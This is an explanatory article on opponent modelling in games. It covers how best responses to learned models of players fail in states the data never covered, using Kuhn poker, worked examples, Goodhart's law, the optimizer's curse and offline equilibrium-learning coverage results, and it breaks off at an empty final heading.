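# Playing against a learned opponent model in situations its data never showed

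## What is an opponent model, and what does it mean to play outside its data?

An opponent model is a rule, learned from records of play, that gives the probability of each action another player might take in each situation. Programmers build such models of poker players, simulated footballers, negotiators and the people who will use a product, and the term "opponent" also covers partners. Programmers use them because someone who knows how a particular player behaves can compute a strategy that earns more against that player than an all-purpose strategy would. But a strategy computed from the model may well lead to situations that never arose in the recorded play, where the model's probabilities are guesses. Acting on those guesses can produce a loss where the calculation predicted a profit.

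### A game small enough to see whole

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn analysed in 1950, has three cards (jack, queen and king) and one size of bet. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) uses it to study opponent modelling because a complete game-theoretic analysis already existed. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card; the third card stays hidden. Player 1 then bets one chip or passes. If player 1 bets, player 2 either calls, and the higher card wins, or folds and gives up the pot. If player 1 passes, player 2 either passes too, and the higher card wins, or bets, and player 1 must call or fold.

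Suppose player 2 holds the queen and player 1 bets. Player 1 has either the king or the jack, but player 2 can't tell which. Game theorists group positions that the player to move can't tell apart into an *information set*. In Kuhn poker, each player has six. A *strategy* gives a probability for every action in every information set. The two players' strategies and the random deal together determine how often each situation arises, which is called the *state distribution*. Changing either strategy changes this distribution.

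Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, define the remaining terms. A *best response* is a strategy with the highest expected return against a given opponent strategy. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees at least a fixed average result, called the *value of the game*, against any opponent.

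In Kuhn poker, most of player 2's choices are common sense. The exceptions are how often to call a bet with the queen and how often to bluff with the jack after a pass. In equilibrium, player 2 does each one time in three. Player 1 has many equilibrium strategies, one for each probability γ, from 0 to 1, of betting with the king. For a given γ, player 1 bluffs with the jack with probability γ/3 and calls with the queen with probability (1 + γ)/3. All of these strategies lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because acting first is a disadvantage.

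Player 1 can do better only if player 2 plays badly. Suppose player 2 folds every queen to a bet and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. Player 1's best response is then to bet every jack, because the queen will fold, and to pass with every king, because a bet would win nothing extra and a pass may draw a bluff. This earns 1/9 of a chip per hand. *Exploitation* is what a strategy earns against a particular opponent above the value of the game, here 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6. *Exploitability* is how far below that value the worst possible opponent can push the strategy's earnings. If player 1 still calls with a third of the queens, an opponent who calls every bet with the queen takes 7/18 of a chip per hand, so the exploitability is 7/18 − 1/18 = 1/3. Player 1 therefore risks twice what it stands to gain, and the result depends on whether player 2 really folds its queens.

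### Two ways to build the model, and what each outputs where it has no data

The older method is to count how often the opponent takes each action. For each information set where the records show the opponent acting, Johanson and Bowling divide the number of times the opponent took an action by the number of times the set came up. This requires records that show both players' cards. In ordinary play a fold hides them, as Ganzfried (2025) points out in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, so the modeller cannot be sure which count to increase.

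In an *unseen state*, a situation in which the records contain no action by the modelled player, the fraction is zero over zero, so the modeller has to choose what to predict. One way is to use a *default policy*, a behaviour that the model assumes wherever it has no observations. Johanson and Bowling's poker models always call in such states. Another way is to start every counter with a few pretend observations. Hoehn and colleagues started with one for each of two options, so the model predicts fifty-fifty until it has real observations. They also found that two pretend observations worked better than twenty, because real ones soon outweighed them. An unseen state has no real observations, so even the weakest starting assumption determines the entire prediction.

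*Behavioural cloning* trains a model, usually a neural network, to predict recorded actions by supervised learning. The model takes a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each action. It can do this without ever dividing zero by zero, so it returns an answer for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data.

Research on networks in general gives two conflicting accounts of how they respond to inputs far from their data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) review the more alarming one in *Exactness at Inference*. Networks with the common piecewise-linear design divide their inputs into regions and apply one linear rule in each. The outermost regions are unbounded, so their rules extend indefinitely, and a classifier can become arbitrarily confident far from its data. Checking whether several networks agree may not help either. In a test by Rocha and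 colleagues, ensembles of networks gave confident wrong answers on inputs far from their data.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found instead that predictions drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This happened across eight datasets of images and text. The constant was close to the best prediction possible without using the input, which for a classifier is the overall mix of labels in the training data. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so the output depends mostly on terms that don't vary with the input. They also report exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network. None of the data came from games, but if the pattern also holds for a cloned player, the model's prediction in an unseen state is roughly the player's average behaviour over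 the whole record, regardless of the situation.

Kuhn poker shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the records come from hands in which player 1 followed the equilibrium strategy with γ = 0. That strategy never opens with a bet. The records can therefore be as long as anyone likes and still contain nothing on how player 2 answers one. Suppose they do show player 2 bluffing with a third of the jacks. Bluffing into a queen pays only if the queen calls less than a third of the time, and here is what various models might supply for that number:

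| Source of the prediction | Chance that the queen calls a bet | Player 1's best response to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy: always call | 1 | Bet every king, never bluff |
| Equal pretend observations | 1/2 | Bet every king, never bluff |
| Network that falls back on the average share of bets in the records | 4/9 | Bet every king, never bluff |
| Network that extends the pattern "a queen always passes" | 0 | Bluff with every jack, pass every king |

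All four models fit the same records, but no evidence supports any of the four numbers, and one of them reverses the strategy. In a game this small, a player can easily fix this by placing a few bets and watching how the opponent responds. But Johanson and Bowling count about 9 × 10^17 game states in two-player limit Texas hold'em, and no archive of hands will cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

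### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now apply this to any measure that stops tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure. For an agent with an opponent model, the goal is the *actual return*, which is what its strategy earns against the real player. The measure, or proxy, is the *modelled return*, which is what the strategy earns against the model.

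Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link can break:

- **Regressional.** Choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a basketball team picked by height alone, which will disappoint anyone who expects skill to match stature.
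- **Extremal.** Optimisation leads outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal.
- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal go together, but pushing on the proxy does not move the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with different goals, takes advantage of the fact that someone is optimising the proxy.

Regressional and extremal failures are easy to confuse because both begin with too little data. A regressional failure can occur when a player who calls a third of the time calls only three times in twenty hands, and a best response relies on that unrepresentative sample. More hands of the same kind shrink the error, and a small error does limited harm. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) proves that if the model has the probability of every option right to within ε/(MN), where N is the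 number of options open to the opponent and M is the largest payoff, then modelled and actual return differ by at most ε. In an unseen state, nothing keeps the model that close, and more hands of the same kind never will. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between the two failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation. They add that an extremal failure may give no sign under weak optimisation and then set in abruptly.

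In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal version, the true goal G(s) and the proxy M(s) are functions of s, which here stands for a candidate strategy. An optimiser keeps only the strategies for which M(s) is at least some threshold c, and raising c means optimising harder. A best response to the model is a strategy that survives at the highest c any strategy can meet. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the surviving strategies come from a region where M and G are no longer related as they were among ordinary cases.

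This can happen in two ways. With *model insufficiency*, one true relationship holds everywhere, but the proxy is a simplification that fits only the observed part of it. The standard case is a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, where the neglected terms are small within that stretch and large beyond it. With a *change in regime*, the relationship itself is different elsewhere. In their notation, G = M + x when M is at or below some level a, and G = M + y above it. Their example is wind speed, which varies with height according to one rule up to the top of the atmospheric boundary layer and another above it, so someone who learned the lower rule perfectly could still be wrong higher up.

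Both have counterparts in card games. A player may follow one rule throughout, such as "call when the pot is worth the risk", which the model has reduced to "a queen passes" because the two rules never conflicted in the recorded hands. This is insufficiency, and a richer model or better background knowledge might fix it without new data. Or the player may act from habit in small pots and calculate in large ones. If the recorded hands all had small pots, only observing large ones will reveal the change, however good the model is. A modeller cannot tell from the records alone which of these two players they face.

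Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the scheme to systems with several agents. The paper treats opponent models as a central part of any such system, and as approximations that over-optimisation will break like any other. It lists five further failures:

- *Accidental steering*: several agents, none of them intending it, jointly push a system into an extreme region, as when fleets in different waters together exhaust a fish stock.
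- *Coordination failure*: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way.
- *Adversarial optimisation*: one agent seeks out the cases that another agent's model handles worst.
- *Input spoofing and filtering*: an agent plants false evidence or withholds true evidence.
- *Goal co-option*: an agent tampers directly with the system that another one runs on.

A best response can go wrong in unseen states even if the other player never changes its behaviour, hides nothing and intends no harm, because the learner's own search steers play into those states. This is closer to the plain extremal failure, and here the learner has mismodelled another player's behaviour.

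### The failure, and two things that look like it

Three conditions define it:

1. The modeller fitted the model to limited play, so that some states are unseen.
2. The agent chose its strategy to maximise modelled return.
3. The strategy reaches unseen states in which the model and the real player differ.

If the data had no gaps, there would be nothing to guess. If the agent picked its strategy on other grounds than its predicted gain against the model, it may still reach unseen states and lose there, but only by bad luck, because the model's overestimates did not influence the choice. And if the strategy stays among recorded situations, wrong guesses elsewhere do no harm. The last row of the table meets all three conditions if the real player 2 calls every bet with the queen. The agent then loses 7/18 of a chip per hand instead of gaining the modelled 1/9. Testing the model on hands held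 back from the same records would not have revealed the problem, because those hands contain no opening bets either.

Now suppose that player 2, who has never faced a bet, really would fold every queen. The records, the model and the strategy are the same as before, but this time the profit is real. Good players look for such positions. Manheim mentions chess engines that may learn to choose the openings in which a given opponent is weakest. Leading play into unfamiliar positions is therefore not a flaw in itself. It matters whether the opponent is really weak there or only modelled as weak, but the modelled return is the same in both cases.

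The other problem that resembles playing outside the data is an opponent who changes. Ganzfried and Sun describe players who improve with practice, players who adapt to the learner, and players who begin very conservatively so they can turn aggressive once the learner tries to exploit their caution. A run of poor cards can also make someone look timid unintentionally, and the player may notice that reputation and decide to use it. In all these cases the model can go wrong in situations where it has plenty of data, because the data are out of date. Correcting this requires newer records, whereas an unseen state requires records that cover more situations. Hoehn and colleagues set changing opponents aside as a hard problem and assumed a fixed strategy as the obvious first step.

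Whether a player has changed strategy or reached an unseen state can depend on what "state" includes. Suppose player 2 starts calling more often because player 1 has bluffed twenty times in a row. If "state" means only the cards and bets of the present hand, player 2 has changed strategy. If it also includes the history of the match, player 2 may have had the same strategy all along, and the records never contained the state that follows twenty bluffs.

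## Why does a best response to the model head for unseen states?

In this constructed example, which is not from the literature, an agent chooses Stop, Left or Right. Stop ends the game and gives the agent 0. After Left or Right, the opponent sees the choice and then folds or calls. Left gives the agent +1 if the opponent folds and −1 if the opponent calls. Right gives the agent +1 on a fold and −3 on a call.

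The records contain 100 games in which somebody chose Left, and the opponent folded in 60 of them. Nobody in the records chose Right, so the model's prediction for Right is a guess. Suppose the model predicts that the opponent would fold 90% of the time after Right, but the real opponent would fold only 30%.

| Choice | Chance of a fold, model | Chance of a fold, real opponent | Modelled return | Actual return |
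|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 60% | 60% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Right | 90% | 30% | +0.6 | −1.8 |

The best response to the model is Right. The model predicts that Right will earn 0.6 per game, but it actually loses 1.8. Left would have earned 0.2, and Stop would have broken even.

The agent chooses by comparing three numbers, without accounting for the fact that one of them is a guess. If p is the predicted chance of a fold, Right is worth p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which beats Left's 0.2 once p exceeds 80%. If the guess is lower, the agent goes Left, however wrong the guess is. Several of the ways of filling gaps described earlier would lead it Left here: "always call" makes Right worth −3, an even split makes it −1, and the opponent's average of 60% makes it −0.6. The agent therefore takes the loss only if the model overestimates the chance of a fold by a large amount.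 That would be bad luck with a single unseen branch, but it is almost certain to happen somewhere when there are a great many.

### Many branches, and the most flattering error

In a variant of the game, n separate unseen branches replace Right, all with the same payoffs and the same true 30% chance of a fold. In each branch, independently, the model's estimate of that chance is correct with probability 0.7, too low (0%) with probability 0.2 and too high (90%) with probability 0.1. The average estimate is 0.7 × 30% + 0.2 × 0% + 0.1 × 90% = 30%, so the model has no general bias.

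The agent switches away from Left if any of the n guesses is 90%, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Unseen branches | Chance that the agent enters one | Average modelled return | Average actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 1 | 10% | +0.24 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 65% | +0.46 | −1.10 |
| 30 | 96% | +0.58 | −1.72 |

Guesses that are too low don't offset those that are too high, because the agent never acts on the low ones. Each added branch raises the modelled return and lowers the actual return. The same table describes harder search if n is the number of branches examined. An agent that looks at one unseen branch is fairly safe, while one that looks at thirty almost always finds a mistake to act on. The number of branches also grows quickly, since two options at each of ten turns make 1,024 plans.

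Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate then appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for ten options and 2.0 for thirty.

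The effect weakens when the options' true values differ. Expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they lie three apart, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), which replaced figures that a simulation error had made too small. In the constructed game, a recorded option with a higher value would protect the agent in the same way. If Left were worth 0.7, the agent would still choose it when the model guessed 90% folds after Right.

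Their Bayesian remedy pulls each estimate back towards what one would have expected before seeing the data, and pulls harder where the data are weak. In an unseen state, the estimate is simply that prior expectation, so the remedy works if the expectation is good. In the table above, the true figure is always 30% in branches where the guess is 90%. A modeller who knew this would lower the guess and stay with Left, but could learn it only by watching the opponent in such branches, or in others known to resemble them.

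The same result appears in Connect4, a larger game in which the first player can force a win. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) trained a behavioural clone of a perfect first player and played it against an approximate best response to the clone. The clone won none of its games. Anyone using it as an opponent model would therefore have found a strategy that loses every game to the real player.

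The clone also won nothing against a near-perfect solver that had not trained against it, so targeted search was not the only cause. Since the clone had copied a perfect player, it presumably made its losing moves in positions missing from its data, and any good play seems to have been enough to reach those positions.

### Accurate on average, wrong where the agent goes

Records show how a player responded to the opponents it happened to meet, and a best response usually plays differently from those opponents, so it tends to reach states the records don't cover. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) describes the difficulty as having to know what the recorded expert would have done after an arbitrary deviation by another player. Tests of average accuracy barely measure whether a model can predict this.

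Suppose that the person who produced the 100 records chooses Right once in a thousand games and Left otherwise. There is then a 90% chance that the records contain no example of Right. Now test the model on fresh games by the same person. Its predicted chance of a fold is exact after Left and off by 60 percentage points after Right, so the average error is

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 60 = 0.06 percentage points.

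Once the agent always chooses Right, the model's average error rises a thousandfold, from 0.06 points, which almost anyone would call excellent, to 60 points. The model is the same in both cases, but the state distribution has changed, and with it the weight of each error in the average.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a smooth version of the same problem. A decision-maker chooses a treatment level t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly to zero at t = 1. The analyst has unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over all levels and fits one straight line through the origin. If the peak is at 0.99, the mean squared error is about 0.0033 times the square of the peak outcome, so the fit looks excellent. But the fitted line keeps rising, so the optimiser chooses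 t = 1, where the line predicts 99.5% of the peak outcome and the true outcome is zero.

The data in this example include the drop, so it is not quite an unseen state, and a model flexible enough to fit a curve would capture it. Even with complete coverage, a low average error is weak evidence that the model is accurate at the point an optimiser will choose.

Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using artificial data in which no assignment rule could beat a random one. The usual method, which evaluates a rule by a fitted model's predictions, still produced illusory employment gains of around 60%. Studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75% using similar methods. Those gains may be real, and one of the teams has since established gains with a method that needs no model of the missing outcomes, but the simulation shows that the original figures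 were not enough to settle the matter. Bastani and colleagues also found 55 comparable papers in the journal *Management Science*. All but two used a model to evaluate decisions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen them. An agent that reports its modelled return as its expected profit is also evaluating its decisions with the model that chose them.

### The gap between actual and modelled return

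Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, give an exact expression for the difference. Write π for the agent's strategy, β for the real player's strategy and μ for the opponent model. Let gap(s) be the actual return minus the modelled return, counted from state s onwards, so that a negative gap means disappointment. Then:

gap(s) = Σ π(a₁|s) · P(s′|s, a₁, a₂) · [β(a₂|s) − μ(a₂|s)] · [r + γV(s′)]

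  + Σ π(a₁|s) · β(a₂|s) · P(s′|s, a₁, a₂) · γ · gap(s′)

Both sums run over the agent's actions a₁, the other player's actions a₂ and the next states s′. P is the chance that the game moves from s to s′ after those actions, and r is the immediate reward. V(s′) is the modelled return from s′ onwards. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less unless it is 1.

The first line is the error that arises in s itself. For each reply, it multiplies the difference between the real and predicted probabilities by the reply's value under the model. If the model predicts these probabilities correctly, every term is zero. The second line adds up the errors from later states, weighted by how often the agent's strategy and the *real* player's strategy lead there.

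In the constructed game, the opponent does not act at the start, so the first line is zero there. After Left it is zero as well, because the model's 60% is correct. After Right it is

(0.3 − 0.9) × (+1) + (0.7 − 0.1) × (−3) = −2.4,

which is the distance from the promised +0.6 to the actual −1.8. The second line carries this back to the start, multiplied by the probability that the agent goes Right.

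Suppose the agent learns gradually, choosing Right with probability q and Left otherwise. Its modelled return is 0.2 + 0.4q and its actual return is 0.2 − 2q. Each increase in q raises the modelled return but lowers the actual return by five times as much. Wu and colleagues conclude more generally that improvement against the model does not guarantee improvement against the player.

They also prove that the gap is zero for every possible reward function if and only if the model and the real player behave identically in every state visited when the agent plays its strategy against the real player. If the two agree in all these states, the first line of the recursion is zero each time, so there is no error to pass back. Conversely, if they differ in some visited state, one can choose rewards for the replies in that state that make the gap nonzero.

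The theorem applies to a model paired with a particular strategy. The model in the example passes the check when the agent always goes Left and fails when the agent always goes Right. Computing a best response usually changes the strategy, so a check made with the old strategy may not apply to the new one.

The words "for every possible reward function" also matter, because with one fixed set of payoffs, an overestimate in one branch may happen to cancel an underestimate in another. The errors are unlikely to keep cancelling once the agent optimises, since it will shift its play towards the overestimated branch. The result also applies to a narrower setting than poker, as Wu and colleagues assume two players who can both see the whole state. They use the result to motivate an algorithm that plans for the worst case wherever there is no data.

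### How errors accumulate over a long game

A single bad guess about the opponent can lose a short game, and in a long game small errors can also add up. Theorists have mostly studied this accumulation for one agent with an imperfect model of its environment. That setting includes play against a fixed opponent, because the opponent's replies are then part of how the environment moves from one state to the next.

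Let δ be the largest total probability that the model puts on wrong replies in any state. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tracks how much of the modelled play still overlaps with real play. After t turns, the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. If δ is 2%, this lower bound is about 82% after ten turns and 36% after fifty.

Older proofs added δ for each turn, which after a hundred turns would mean that the model had misplaced 200% of the probability. In Lobel and Parr's version the drift levels off, because play that has already left the predicted course cannot leave it again. With rewards between 0 and 1 per turn, an error of 1% and a discount factor of 0.99, which in effect makes the agent look about 100 turns ahead, the old bound allows the predicted value to be wrong by 99 out of a possible 100, and the new one by about 50. Lobel and Parr also construct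 a case that reaches their bound, so nobody can improve on it without further assumptions.

Half the total value is a lot for a 1% error, and even that figure assumes that δ holds in every state. In unseen states, the error can be as high as 100%. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the bound that needs only the average error on the data, but adds a second term for how far the new strategy departs from the one that collected the data. Better fitting reduces only the first term. With several opponents, the bound in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) adds up the errors of the opponent models and multiplies the sum by the number of simulated turns. This is one reason programmers often simulate only a few turns at a time, fewer than ten in work that the survey cites.

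Experiments do not always make it clear that accumulated errors are the cause. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a donation game where each player's reputation affects what others later give it. The agent learned models of two fixed opponents, and the largest error on an even grid of test inputs was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the modelled payoff exceeded the actual average of 2.8 per interaction by about 1.0. Lin and colleagues suggest that small errors, mostly in the agent's favour, compounded over some 50 interactions. That may be right, but the gap existed before the agent changed its strategy, so its search for a better one cannot have created the gap.

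The agent often did well despite the inflated payoff. In seven of ten runs it found a discriminating strategy, and these runs averaged 94% of what an agent with access to the opponents' exact rules earned. If a model overstates every strategy's payoff by the same amount, the best strategy still ranks first, but errors that change the ranking can lead the agent to choose a worse one.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies how models rank strategies. It calls a model exploitable if it ranks one strategy above another that is actually better, which is different from exploiting an opponent. The model in the constructed game is exploitable in this sense because it values Right 0.4 above Left, when Right is actually worth 2.0 less.

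The paper proves that reversals are practically unavoidable in finite problems. If the agent can vary its probabilities continuously, even within a small range, the model will put some pair of strategies in the wrong order unless it ranks every strategy as reality does or rates them all equal. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal strategies does not prevent this. However, the reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount, and the theorem does not imply that an optimiser will choose the worse one.

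A second result in the paper, more useful here, concerns the size of the reversals. If reversals of up to one turn's maximum reward are tolerable, the agent can safely look 11 turns ahead when δ is 1%. To look 101 turns ahead, it needs δ at 0.01%, so δ must be a hundred times smaller for a horizon roughly ten times as long. If the model may be completely wrong in some state, as it may be in an unseen one, the safe horizon is two turns.

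### Guesses and sampling noise

Left's estimated return is also uncertain, because a hundred games is a small sample. The standard error of the fold rate is about 5 percentage points, so an opponent who folded 60 times may really fold 55% or 65% of the time, and Left's return is 0.2 give or take 0.1. The noise is worse in poker because, as Ganzfried and Sun point out, a small sample reflects both the opponent's deliberate randomising and the luck of the deal.

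Four hundred games of Left would halve the standard error for Left without improving the estimate for Right, but even a few observations of Right would make a mistake much less likely. Suppose the model estimates how often the opponent folds from the share of folds in its data. Right then looks better than Left only if that share is above 80%. After one observation of the real opponent, the chance that Right wrongly looks better is 30%. After three it is 2.7%, because all three would have to be folds, and after five it is 0.24%. Five observations of a state therefore make a large difference to this decision, even though that state and an unseen one may look about equally obscure in a large archive.

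However, the selection effect can bring the noise back. With a hundred branches like Right, each seen three times, there is a 93% chance that at least one shows three folds out of three, and the agent will choose such a branch. A simple fix here is to check the chosen branch in a second batch of games. The run of folds will not usually repeat, and the estimate will fall back towards 30%.

Evaluating the response with a second model trained on a new batch of data does not correct for guesses about unseen states, just as testing on held-back hands failed in Kuhn poker. The second model may well make the same guesses as the first. Bastani and colleagues explain more generally that splitting the data between choosing a decision and evaluating it removes optimism caused by noise, but not optimism caused by a systematic error that both halves share. They show that this can happen even when the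 type of model can represent the truth, because the usual safeguards against overfitting pull predictions towards a standard value where data are scarce.

### When a wrong guess does no harm

Errors in unseen states are common, and many of them cost nothing. For a choice between one action by the opponent and another, the recursion reduces to a product:

gap = (real chance of a fold − predicted chance) × (payoff on a fold − payoff on a call).

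In the example this is −0.6 × 4 = −2.4. The effect on the agent's total is this number multiplied by the probability that the agent enters the branch.

The model's guess may be right, or close enough that the best choice stays the same. If the real opponent folded to Right 85% of the time, the model's 90% would overstate the return (0.6 against 0.4), but Right would still be the best choice. Viano and colleagues also cloned equilibrium play in a race between two agents on a three-by-three grid. A clone that treated each position as unrelated to the others fitted its data perfectly but could still be exploited. When the clone instead described positions with features from a neural network, its exploitability fell to zero as the data grew. The similarities the network picked up evidently carried over to positions the data did not cover. A hand-designed set of features did not achieve this,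 and Viano and colleagues say suitable ones are difficult to find.

The unseen branch may also look unattractive to the agent. A guess of 60% folds after Right is twice the true figure, but it makes Right worth −0.6, so the agent goes Left. Steep penalties have the same effect. If a call after Right lost the agent 19 instead of 3, the model's 90% would value the branch at −1, and the agent would refuse it partly for the wrong reason. If the real opponent folded to Right 95% of the time, the branch in the original game would be worth 0.8, but an agent whose model estimated 60% would settle for 0.2. It would never discover the error, because it would keep playing Left. The agent would miss a gain but still receive the value its model predicted.

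Finally, the payoff may hardly depend on what the opponent does. Suppose Right paid 0.30 on a fold and 0.25 on a call. The model's error of 60 percentage points would then change the expected return by 0.03, and Right would be the best choice whatever the opponent did. A poker player with an unbeatable hand is partly in this position, because wrongly guessing whether the opponent will call affects how much the player wins but cannot make the player lose.

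## How much of the opponent's play must the data show?

How much the data must show depends on the agent's task. Earning as much as possible from one opponent with a fixed strategy takes the least data. Finding a strategy that is safe against any opponent takes more. Copying a player so well that nobody can exploit the copy can take even more.

### One fixed opponent

An agent facing a fixed opponent effectively has a single-agent problem. Cui and Du (2022) use this easier problem as a comparison in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*. In the single-agent problem, the data need to cover only the states the best strategy reaches and the action it takes in each.

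Cui and Du measure coverage by dividing how often each state-action pair comes up under the strategy by how often it comes up in the records. If a strategy leads to a state in one game out of ten and the records contain it in one out of a thousand, the ratio is 100. The agent then needs 100,000 recorded games to learn as much about that state as it would from 1,000 games with its own strategy. If the records never contain the state, the ratio is infinite.

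An agent can choose a worse strategy even when the data cover the best one. In the game with Stop, Left and Right, the records covered Left, the best choice, but the agent went Right. The theory therefore assumes a learner that uses *conservative estimates*, meaning it deliberately lowers its estimates where it has little data. If Right had been the best choice, no method could have learned that from those records.

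### Why recording the equilibrium is not enough

An agent that will meet unknown opponents may prefer an equilibrium strategy. In poker, it can compute one from the rules, without any records. Cui and Du study games in which the agent must learn the payoffs from data. They use two small games that differ in a single payoff to prove that records of equilibrium play are not enough to find an equilibrium. In both games, player 1 picks a row and wants a high number, while player 2 picks a column and wants a low one.

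| | Player 2 plays b₁ | Player 2 plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a₁ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Player 1 plays a₂ | not in the records (0 in game A, 1 in game B) | 0.75 |

In game A, the equilibrium is a₁ against b₁. If player 1 switched, its payoff would drop from 0.25 to 0, and if player 2 switched, it would concede 0.50 instead of 0.25. In game B, the equilibrium is a₂ against b₂. If player 1 switched, its payoff would drop from 0.75 to 0.50, and if player 2 switched, it would concede 1 instead of 0.75. The records contain both pairs, so they cover the equilibrium whichever game is real, but they fit both games equally well, however long they are.

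Player 1's best option is to hedge. Suppose it plays a₂ with probability p. In game A, an opponent can limit its payoff to 0.25(1 − p), which is 0.25p below the value of the game. In game B, the shortfall is 0.5 − 0.75p as long as p is at most 1/2. At p = 1/2 both shortfalls are 1/8, and any other p makes one of them larger. Player 2 has the same problem in reverse, and the two players' exploitabilities add up to the 0.25 in Cui and Du's theorem.

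The missing entry is what a player would earn by deviating. In game A, it is what player 1 would earn by leaving a₁ while player 2 stays with b₁. In game B, it is the result if player 2 leaves b₂. Nobody can confirm an equilibrium without knowing what such deviations earn. Cui and Du therefore require *unilateral coverage*, which means the data must cover every pair of strategies in which one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other plays any strategy.

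The data may need to show only a small share of the possible combinations of the players' actions. If each of two players has ten actions and the equilibrium uses one action each, the data needs to include only 19 of the 100 combinations. In rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium mixes all three throws, it needs to include all nine.

Cui and Du also prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient. With n recorded games and a largest coverage ratio of C, the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), so halving it takes four times as much data. Later work, including *Beyond Pessimism* (2026), still relies on this condition, and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to games where the players' interests are not directly opposed.

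The condition is necessary only in that no weaker one works for every game. If player 1 knew from another source that the missing payoff was at most 0.25, it could choose a₁ without further data. The missing payoff is irrelevant against a fixed player who always chooses b₂, because the records show that a₂ earns 0.75 and a₁ earns 0.50.

A missing payoff can also stand for the rest of a longer game. If a₂ and b₁ lead to a position where player 2 must act again, and the data doesn't include that position, the payoff depends on how player 2 acts there.

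### Perfect copies that are easy to exploit

A behavioural clone may match the recorded players exactly and still predict them poorly in situations the recordings don't cover. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* explains this with two measures. The *value gap* is how much worse off a player is when everyone follows the copied strategies instead of the originals. The *regret gap* is how much more a player could gain by deviating from the copies than from the originals. A navigation app trained on an earlier app's routes could have a value gap of zero, since drivers who follow its directions would do as well as before. Its regret gap could still be large, because the old routes don't show what the earlier app would have told the other drivers after one driver ignored its directions.

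The paper proves that the value gap can be zero while the regret gap is almost as large as possible. In its example, two partners share all rewards over H turns. Both experts start with action a₁, which leads along a path with no reward. If partner 1 chose a₂ instead, play would reach a state that never appears in the records. If partner 1 then played a₂ again while partner 2 played a₁, they would enter a path that gives a reward of 1 per turn. The real partner 2 would play a₃ in that state, so partner 1 would gain nothing by deviating. The copy of partner 2 matches the expert in every recorded state but plays a₁ in this unrecorded one, so partner 1 can gain H − 2 by deviating from the copied strategies.

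Suppose partner 1 uses the copy as its opponent model in a game of 100 turns. The best response to the copy is the detour, which has a modelled return of 98 but returns 0 with the real partner.

In a zero-sum game, the same mistake lowers a player's payoff. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with only three states. Player 2 first chooses between a state where neither player wins anything and a contest that player 1 wins by 1 on average if both play the equilibrium. Player 2 therefore never enters the contest in the records, so a copy of player 1 trained on them can't learn how player 1 plays it. Entering may be the better choice against such a copy, but it loses at least 1 on average against the real player 1.

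Freihaut and colleagues call entering the contest an *irrational* deviation, because an equilibrium player would punish it. They prove that covering only the rational deviations, those an equilibrium player could not punish, is not enough. The records must also cover states reached by best responses to any strategy, including bad copies of the expert. Otherwise, every method that learns only from fixed records fails in some game, even with unlimited data. Behavioural cloning needs a number of records proportional to 1/ε² to reach an error of ε, and no method that uses only fixed records can improve on that rate. If the expert is available, asking it what it would do in the missing states removes the coverage condition.

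*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same group, gives a bound that depends on the particular copy of the expert. The bound multiplies the ordinary sampling error by a coverage ratio for the best responses to the copy when they are played against the real expert. If such a response leads outside the recorded states, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

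### When a copy is safe

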